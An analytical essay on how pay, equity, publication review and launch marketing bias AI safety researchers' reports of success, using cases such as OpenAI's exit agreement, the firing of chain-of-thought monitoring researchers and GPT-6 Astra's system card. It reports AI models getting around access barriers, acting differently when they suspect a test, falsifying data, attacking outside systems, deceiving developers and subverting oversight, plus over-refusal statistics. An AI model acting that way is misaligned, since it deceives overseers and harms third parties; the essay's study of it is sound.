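# How incentives distort AI safety researchers' reports that their own work is succeeding

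## What it means for a safety agenda to work, and who reports it

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Much of it takes place within agendas, which are lines of research that people pursue over years based on a shared idea of how the work will reduce risk. People outside the field who want to know whether an agenda is succeeding have to rely heavily on its proponents, meaning those who work on it, fund it or have publicly staked a reputation on it. When outsiders read that a safety method works, the source is usually the team that built it.

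Such a self-report may be correct, but readers often have little to check it against. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the branch of safety research that tries to make AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, while nine discussed their own limitations in some substance. This evidence is thin, because Navaie was arguing for stricter research norms and judged all the papers alone, and because a paper cannot cite a replication run after it appears. Outside evaluation is also common elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 211 of 248 sources reporting on AI models' social impacts after release were entirely the work of third parties. But an assessment of a released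 model does not usually show whether the research agenda behind its safety measures is working.

### Three research areas

Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers study the activity inside a trained neural network as it processes particular inputs, break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The result is a description of a mechanism. For example, researchers found that one small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits as a person would. Interpretability would succeed if such knowledge let people predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, monitor it for dangerous reasoning or change its behaviour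 precisely. Sharkey and colleagues, many of them at AI companies or safety non-profits, wrote in January 2025 that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" on most of its goals.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves. A judge, human or AI, that is weaker than the system evaluates its answer, and developers can use the verdict as a training signal. In debate, one of the main proposals, the judge also hears arguments from an AI critic, which may expose a flaw that the judge would have missed alone. Success would mean that the verdicts stay reliable as the gap in skill between system and judge widens. But in a 2025 study of four oversight games, described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate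 did best at a given gap in skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Post-training safety is training that developers apply after a model's initial training, using examples, ratings or written principles, to make it refuse harmful requests and act as intended. To succeed, it must also keep the model useful, which rules out a model that refuses everything. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a small open model to refuse requests for political persuasion. Its unsafe responses on three broader tests of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of harmless prompts on a separate test rose from 2% to 74%. The team published both results and showed that training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts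 removes much of the excess refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three post-training methods on three small models. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, preserves general capability and responds to small corrections, but no method achieved all three.

### Four levels of claim

"It works" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before:

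1. The method has an effect.
2. It beats simpler methods.
3. It holds up in tests by others.
4. It reduces risk from frontier models, the most capable systems of the day.

Suppose a team builds a monitor that reads a coding model's internal activity and flags when the model is about to write a backdoor, a deliberate security hole, into a program. The team tests it on 100 programs with planted backdoors and 100 clean ones. It flags 80 of the backdoored programs and one of the clean ones. The monitor clearly has an effect, and the result shows that the model's internal activity carries a usable signal.

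The team then compares the monitor with a baseline, the easier method that a sensible developer would otherwise use. Here that could be a second AI model that only reads the finished code. If the code reader catches 85 backdoors with the same single false alarm, the monitor's effect is still real, but the easier method does better. The monitor might still be worth using if it catches backdoors that the code reader misses, but the team would have to test the two together to find out.

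Suppose the team improves the monitor until it catches 92, so that it beats the baseline on the team's own model and backdoors. An outside group then writes new backdoors, switches to another model, and finds that the monitor catches 55 while the code reader catches 84. Both groups reported accurate numbers, but the monitor's advantage did not carry over to the new model and backdoors.

Suppose instead that the monitor still catches 92% of planted backdoors in every outside test, with false alarms still at 1%. Whether it reduces risk depends on facts those tests didn't measure. If ten sessions in a million contain a real backdoor, the monitor will catch about nine and also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions. Staff would have to review more than a thousand false alarms for each real backdoor they found. A company might lack the staff to do this, or might never switch the monitor on. And the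 backdoors a dangerous model wrote without being told to might look nothing like the planted ones.

Published safety tests leave much the same gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. As a partial remedy they propose weighting a test result by how often the situation arises in real use:

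calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Such requests make up about 0.05% and 0.14% of real queries, respectively. Multiplying these shares by the rates of non-refusal gives roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity, about a sixfold difference before rounding, despite the similar refusal rates. This estimate measures exposure rather than harm, and it assumes that test prompts resemble what users actually type.

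### Why proponents do most of the judging

The most direct reason is that outsiders lack access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed practice up to December 2025, reports that most outside evaluators can only send text to a frontier model and read its output. That is enough to count refusals, but interpretability work requires access to the model's internals, and testing a training method requires retraining the model. Developers that grant deeper access typically do so under individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. They have some legitimate reasons for caution, since many of the details are trade secrets or would help attackers. These restrictions have begun to loosen. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, piloted what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls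 the first embedded assessment, in which evaluators work with a developer's live internal systems.

Outsiders can also study open models, whose parameters anyone may download, as Nguyen and colleagues did. But the findings may not carry over to the larger systems that the safety claim is about.

That question remains open because of cost. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which shares its main funder with much of the safety field. Testing a finished model is far less expensive, but academic papers still tend to use weaker models than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper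 used models 10.45 points behind the best publicly available one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used a model with a score on the index, so uncertain dating may account for part of the larger figure. *Frontier Lag* did not test why the lag exists. Its sample covers applied studies of capability, so it bears on safety research only by analogy.

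Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies, but that several outside organisations, including METR, already have much of what independent verification would need. In their view, the missing piece is a system that requires this work and pays for it.

Better access and more money would not solve a harder problem, the lack of an agreed measure of reduced risk. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why this is especially difficult for alignment. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, score it and try again, but they cannot test whether an advanced model would do something catastrophic by giving it the chance. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone must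 then judge how well the proxy indicates the real danger. For a new method, the person who devised it generally makes that judgement, and may well have chosen the proxy too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the measurement of AI risk in general as lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, which leaves researchers plenty of room to choose how they measure it.

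### Fraud, error, selective reporting and motivated reasoning

An inflated claim of success can have any of four causes. Only one of them is necessarily dishonest, though people often call such claims dishonest.

Fraud is deliberate fabrication or falsification. The team with the backdoor monitor would commit fraud if it deliberately recorded 92 when the monitor had caught 60.

An honest error is a mistake that the researcher did not intend and would correct on noticing it. The paper by Yu and colleagues appears to contain one. It lists a refusal rate of 80.6% for requests about violence and says they make up 0.79% of real queries. The formula then gives about 1.5 per 1,000 queries, but the paper prints 11.5. For sexual content, the formula gives about 9 per 1,000, but the paper prints 1.2. Swapping the two categories' shares of real queries produces both printed results, so somebody probably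 mixed them up. The error does not help the paper's argument, which holds either way.

Selective reporting means publishing favourable results more often, sooner or more prominently than unfavourable ones. The monitor's builders might try it on six models and write up only the two where it did well. Every number in the paper would be true, and anyone who re-ran the published experiments would confirm them, but leaving out the other four models would mislead readers. A researcher may do this knowingly, or may find the failures too dull to write up.

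Motivated reasoning happens earlier, when researchers judge evidence. People hold welcome results to a lower standard than unwelcome ones, usually without noticing. The monitor's builders search the code for a bug if it catches 40 backdoors, but start writing the paper if it catches 92. Their checks are real, but because they check only low results, the checks only push the number up. The bias can also favour bad news. Researchers quoted in Transformer worry that people who fear dangerous AI may over-interpret experiments as signs of "rogue" behaviour, which would exaggerate the threat rather than the success of safety work.

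Outsiders have difficulty telling these apart, and the size of a discrepancy is weak evidence of anyone's intent. Gringras and Salahshoor use the word "misrepresentation" in their subtitle but note that they do not mean to imply bad faith by individual researchers.

An incentive is a reason to expect bias, but it does not show that a particular claim is false. A team that stands to gain from good news will be inclined to announce success whether or not its method works, so its announcement is weaker evidence of success than a disinterested team's would be, but it is not evidence of failure. Incentives also do not fully determine what people report. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, incidents that nobody had detected at the time. Freedman and Hadfield credit the company for this, but note that the public cannot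 know what other incidents companies keep to themselves. Critics have interests too. Freedman runs an organisation that works on independent verification, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for groups that would carry out the audits they recommend. These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims as well, but not to dismiss them.

Proponents of a safety agenda face four pressures when they report on its success. Many safety researchers are paid, often partly in shares, by the company whose models their results describe. A company launching a model benefits when its safety results reassure customers, investors and regulators. Researchers outside the companies often depend for their next grant on a few donors who hope to see progress. Someone who has spent years on a method, and become known for it, loses standing if it fails.

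## Pay, equity and limits on speech inside AI companies

A company that employs safety researchers can influence what the public reads about their methods without asking anyone to report better results. It decides whom to hire, how much computing power each project gets and which papers researchers may publish. It also largely determines what a researcher would lose by leaving or by speaking without permission.

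How much this matters for the field depends partly on how many safety researchers work for the companies that build frontier models, but nobody seems to have counted them properly. The best available figure comes from a commenter on an online forum, who wrote that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at those companies, but gave no headcount or method. The weighting makes the figure even harder to check, because anyone who treats a job at a leading company as a sign of talent will get a high share almost automatically. "More than half" is a plausible guess about where the influence lies, but too unreliable to use in a calculation.

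### From hiring to publication

Suppose the team with the backdoor monitor works for the company whose coding model it watches. The people who applied to join probably thought such monitors were promising, and those who lose faith in them have more reason to leave. If a team of ten starts with five believers and five doubters, and three doubters resign, five believers and two doubters are left to check the next result. The team as a whole is then less skeptical when it checks results, even though nobody has changed their mind.

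Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists eight recent departures of people known for their concern about safety. It also counts the contributors to a December 2023 announcement of research grants from Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Of the ten who were not in administrative or communications roles, only three were still at the company a few months later. In August 2024, the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo had quit after losing confidence in the company, so he was not a neutral source. These figures also don't show what the people who left thought of any particular safety method, since someone can resign over a company's conduct while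 remaining optimistic about the research.

Testing the monitor on six more models, or against a well-tuned code reader, takes computing power that the company could use to train or run its products. Transformer reports that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained on leaving that the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has since described an era of full commercialisation in which companies must balance training models against serving customers.

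A shortage of computing power can bias reported results toward success if managers give processors first to work that already looks promising or helps a product, or if a team short of processors skips computationally demanding comparisons that might have refuted its claim. The shortage alone does not favour positive results, since it prevents successes and failures alike.

Researchers also need the company's permission to publish a finished paper. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review, with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The changes made it harder for researchers to publish studies, especially those that could expose weaknesses in products or give away commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind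 replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

A company that withholds research to protect a valuable technique mostly hides methods that work, whereas withholding it to protect a product from embarrassment hides failures. A company could easily withhold a paper for the second reason if it showed that the company's own monitor misses half of all backdoors.

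Delaying unfavourable papers distorts the published record less as the record grows. Suppose a company finishes one favourable and one unfavourable safety paper every month, publishes the favourable one at once and holds the other for six months. After a year, readers have seen 12 favourable papers and six unfavourable ones, so two-thirds of the published papers are favourable when the true share is half. After five years the count is 60 to 54, and the delay barely distorts the record as a whole. But it still distorts the record on any method less than six months old, because every published result on that method is favourable.

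DeepMind's reported embargo applied to sensitive papers, whether or not their results were unfavourable, so the actual distortion should be smaller than in this example. Outsiders cannot measure it because they do not know which papers the company held back. Refusing to publish papers at all would be worse than delaying them, because the withheld results would never become public.

### How shares tie a researcher to the company

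OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That average covers about 4,000 employees across all roles, and a few very large grants could raise it well above what a typical safety researcher receives.

These shares vest, meaning that employees come to own them only after a set period of service. Even then, employees of a private company may be unable to sell except in a tender offer, when the company lets staff sell some shares to investors. After the company lists on the stock market, staff usually have to wait through a lockup period before they can sell.

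Leaving the company does not end the financial tie. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Fortune that he had about $700,000 in vested shares, which he could not sell until after OpenAI's stock market listing and the lockup period that follows. He called the shares a "huge proportion" of his net worth (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*).

Shares could influence a researcher through their price or, much more strongly, through the risk of losing the job that provides them. If a researcher with $1.5 million in shares published a finding that the company's monitor is weak, and this lowered the company's value by 0.1%, the researcher would lose only $1,500. That would be a remarkably large effect for one paper, since 0.1% of the $830 billion valuation that Fore gives for OpenAI is $830 million. If the finding cost the researcher the job, they would also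 lose a year's worth of new shares, which at the 2025 average is a thousand times the $1,500 loss.

A rival would probably hire the researcher, which would reduce the loss, but that rival is likely to be another frontier developer that also offers shares. Nolan reports data from the firm Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those figures cover AI staff in general, and safety researchers may make different moves.

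Holding shares does not reliably keep people silent either. Ho said publicly that frontier AI companies were overvalued and urged his former colleagues to sell their shares while they could, at a time when he could not sell his own.

### OpenAI's exit agreement of 2024

Until 2024 OpenAI also used shares that staff had already earned to discourage them from criticising the company after they left. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox who saw the company's exit agreement, wrote that it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to her account, which the blogger Willison quotes, anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Under ordinary vesting, a person who leaves early loses only the shares they have not yet earned. Departing staff reportedly had sixty days to decide. OpenAI could also bar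 former employees from the share sales that were their only chance to turn their equity into cash.

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in the spring of 2024. The equity at stake was worth roughly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

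After Vox published the terms that May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the provision. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if a departing employee declined to sign. He said the company was already rewriting its exit paperwork, and he invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox cast doubt on his claim that he had not known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat.

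The agreement applied to departing employees, so it discouraged criticism after they left but could hardly have pushed a working researcher to report 92 caught backdoors instead of 60. A former member of the monitor team who knew that the published comparison had left out the strongest baseline would have had to risk most of their savings to say so. While those terms applied, the silence of former staff was poor evidence that they had nothing to criticise, because they would probably have kept quiet either way.

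### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI systems and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

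Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Axios that staff must stay six months before their shares vest, so he kept none, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He also criticised OpenAI, although he still held shares in it. Mills observes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, so their shares had presumably vested.

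Coxon faced no special penalty for speaking, since he gave up what anyone leaving early would have given up. But ordinary vesting can affect when the public hears a warning. An employee with the same doubts whose next vesting date is two months away has an obvious reason to wait, and in a field that moves this fast, a warning may lose much of its value in that time.

Coxon's case is weaker evidence about safety claims because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and was not responsible for a safety method whose results he might have inflated. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about the future because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

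### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means looking for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Wang, a co-author, was a programme manager on the safety team. All three advocated this approach, and Balesni and Korbak had been warning colleagues that it could stop working, because models with new designs might do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read.

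Balesni circulated a proposal that companies agree not to build such models. Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating how hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into the model-hosting firm Hugging Face in July.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful while revealing less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones because they suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help with its inquiry. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal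 chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. OpenAI fired all three. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

Each of the three researchers describes a different explanation for being fired. Korbak wrote that he was told only verbally, and without details, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says that the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed its secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

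Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three researchers for their views. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the statement in full. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR each had broken its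 policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations and says it generally keeps such matters private.

The public evidence does not show who is right. In OpenAI's favour, there was a news story to investigate, and the company had tolerated blunt criticism before. While still employed there, Korbak wrote a post, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In the researchers' favour, the three say that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI had also dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner,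 in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he described as a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers.

The effect on remaining staff depends less on OpenAI's true reason for the firings than on what those staff think the rules are. The three wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). This is a second-hand claim from people in dispute with the company, but such fear would make sense even if OpenAI acted fairly. Employees who can't tell which conversations with auditors would get them fired will probably have fewer of them.

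The letter also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with its recommendations. But as thezvi argues, the company would have said it agreed whether or not it meant it, so the statement is weak evidence. Clear written rules, and researchers who use them without damage to their careers, would be better evidence.

### What staff still disclose

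None of these disputes was about an inflated safety result. Kokotajlo refused a restriction on future criticism, Coxon objected to the race between companies, and the letter from the three dismissed researchers dealt mainly with monitoring and access for outside auditors. The cases show that unwelcome speech can cost people money. They are only indirect evidence that companies overstate their safety results, because that inference relies on the reasonable guess that people who fear losing money will withhold some bad news. Direct evidence would come from comparing the safety experiments a company started with those it published, or from outsiders retesting the published claims.

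AI companies and their staff also make a good deal of bad news public. Google DeepMind's researchers published disappointing results on one of their interpretability methods, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models. OpenAI gave METR enough access to reveal the scale of the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ reports that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development.

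The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to Stanciuc, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

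Hubinger's candour appears to conflict with thezvi's claim that current employees are discouraged from discussing such risks, mostly by workplace culture and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. thezvi bases this partly on interviews by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which former employees were more willing to talk than current ones. The two could be compatible if senior staff have more freedom to speak than junior staff, but a few public posts cannot establish that.

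The kind of bad news matters too. Hubinger's admission concerns a problem that no company claims to have solved, and it does not reflect badly on any product on sale. It could even strengthen the case for spending more on alignment research. A finding that the monitor on a current coding product misses half of all backdoors would be more awkward for the company, and the researchers would have to get it through internal review. Such findings are also the hardest for outsiders to make in place of staff, because most outsiders have limited access.

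## Commercial pressure on safety claims at model launches

When an AI company releases a model, it publishes safety results about a product it is trying to sell. The fullest account is usually the system card, which describes the tests the developer ran before release and what they found. A shorter announcement for customers and journalists uses figures from many of the same tests.

Safety tests of a nearly finished model have to fit into the time before its release. Before OpenAI launched its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, three days with a near-final version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible on only two of those days.

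OpenAI published the card on launch day. Six days later it added a warning that an absence of failures in these tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests it had misconfigured. The launch announcement gives Astra 63.4% on one of these tests and the corrected card gives 64.7%, so the mistake probably made the model look slightly worse. But press coverage is concentrated around a launch, so fewer people will see a warning added six days later.

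The company also chooses which results to put in the announcement. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and the company runs ten tests in which chance alone decides which model does better. The new model has about a 95% chance of doing better on at least three, which is enough for a good announcement. A system card that reports all ten lets a reader notice the selection, but few customers will read one.

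### GPT-6 Astra's launch

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned". The press repeated the phrase, as in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. In the system card, OpenAI claimed only that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The launch post lists six alignment results, but only one includes models from another company. On a test of safe computer use that OpenAI designed and ran, Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5%, 11.5% and 18.3% for three Anthropic models. This supports a claim that Astra beat three rival models on one test, but not a claim about all the world's models.

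The system card describes a similar test in more detail. OpenAI tested the models in realistic office software, such as email, web browsing, project management and sales tools. It designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused files or accounts, and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to complete each one. It then counted how often a model took an action the user had not authorised, such as making a purchase or sending out private data. The rate fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and that of destructive actions from 2.9% to zero.

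Those figures come from models running without the confirmation policy, a set of written instructions that tells a model when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default. The size of Astra's advantage depends heavily on whether such protections are switched on:

| Test and set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| System card, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
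| System card, with the policy (the default) | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Launch post, without added protections | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Launch post, with automatic review of risky actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Astra's rate is 82% lower than Sol's without the policy, a difference of fifteen percentage points, and about 63% lower with it, a difference of five points. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second is closer to what a customer who switches models would experience.

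The policy also serves as a baseline for the new model's training. Written instructions alone cut Sol's rate by more than half, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra still did better without the instructions than Sol did with them, so the improvement is more than a good prompt could have achieved. But the two models differ in general ability as well as in safety training. A more capable model may make fewer unauthorised purchases because it understands ambiguous instructions better. To find out how much the safety training contributed, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

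OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 3.4% does not estimate how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. The card also omits the number of tasks and a margin of error for these results. OpenAI says it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which is what the test measures. That training is reasonable, but it makes the result weaker evidence about situations that OpenAI did not anticipate in training.

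OpenAI addressed that problem for some other tests. It built two of them after Astra had finished training. In one of these, models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. A third test offered models a tempting but forbidden target during a nearly impossible hacking exercise, and OpenAI says it had not built training exercises to imitate this test. Astra never attacked the target. The launch post puts Sol's rate at 48%, while the system card puts it at 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, so OpenAI did not always advertise the most flattering contrast it had.

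### Less favourable results in the same documents

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. However, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This is called evaluation awareness, and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with customers.

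OpenAI checked for this by leaving out tasks where either model had expressed such a suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. The check is useful, but it can only catch suspicions a model writes down, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

In its own tests, Apollo found more evaluation awareness, which appeared in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning effort. It also saw much less misconduct from Astra than from Sol. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because of the evaluation awareness and the short testing period.

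The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities to persuade software developers to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether it would attack real targets.

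OpenAI left both outside results out of the alignment section of its launch post. That section does say that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, but only after a run of favourable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists this as the fifth of seven points. A customer who read only the launch post would therefore have a more favourable picture than one who read the card, which OpenAI also published.

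The favourable results helped sell Astra, and OpenAI also wrote that its alignment tests made it confident enough to release the model even though monitoring had become less reliable. The company therefore had two reasons to want good scores, and evaluation awareness makes the scores weaker evidence for both purposes. Transformer, which criticised the launch claim, acknowledged that the card contains extensive evidence that Astra is better aligned than earlier models. That seems right as a comparison between models on OpenAI's tests, but it does not establish that Astra is aligned enough to need less monitoring.

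Anthropic has said that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Evals are tests of a model's behaviour, and few readers of a launch post would take "most aligned" to mean a better score on them.

### What Anthropic tells users and investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes the public offering as the largest on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record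 IPO* (2026).

A registration statement has a different legal effect from a launch post because, under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed to include. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Listing one more risk costs almost nothing compared with the damages a company could owe for concealing a serious one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. If the company had concealed a serious risk and the share price fell to $73 when it came out, the buyers could in principle claim as much as $9.8 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause.

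Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and models that develop too quickly for Anthropic to test properly. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS that companies commonly list many risks in these filings. The page count is therefore poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

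The statements about past events in Anthropic's filing are more informative than its lists of what could go wrong. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that, according to the filing, AI models including Anthropic's own have tried to manipulate or subvert the mechanisms that evaluate and oversee them. Anthropic also told investors that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. The company has little reason to invent such facts, since a false statement would expose it to the same lawsuits as an omission.

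Anthropic's public safety documents also contain many admissions, often with more precise figures. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

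Anthropic's approach to evaluation awareness has also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators found Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested in about 13% of test transcripts. Anthropic said this did not undermine its judgement that the model was safe, but was an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released shortly before the share listing, the company examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. It found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model suspected a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 36% for its previous model, Opus 5.5. The 13% came from a different method, so it is of little use for judging the trend.

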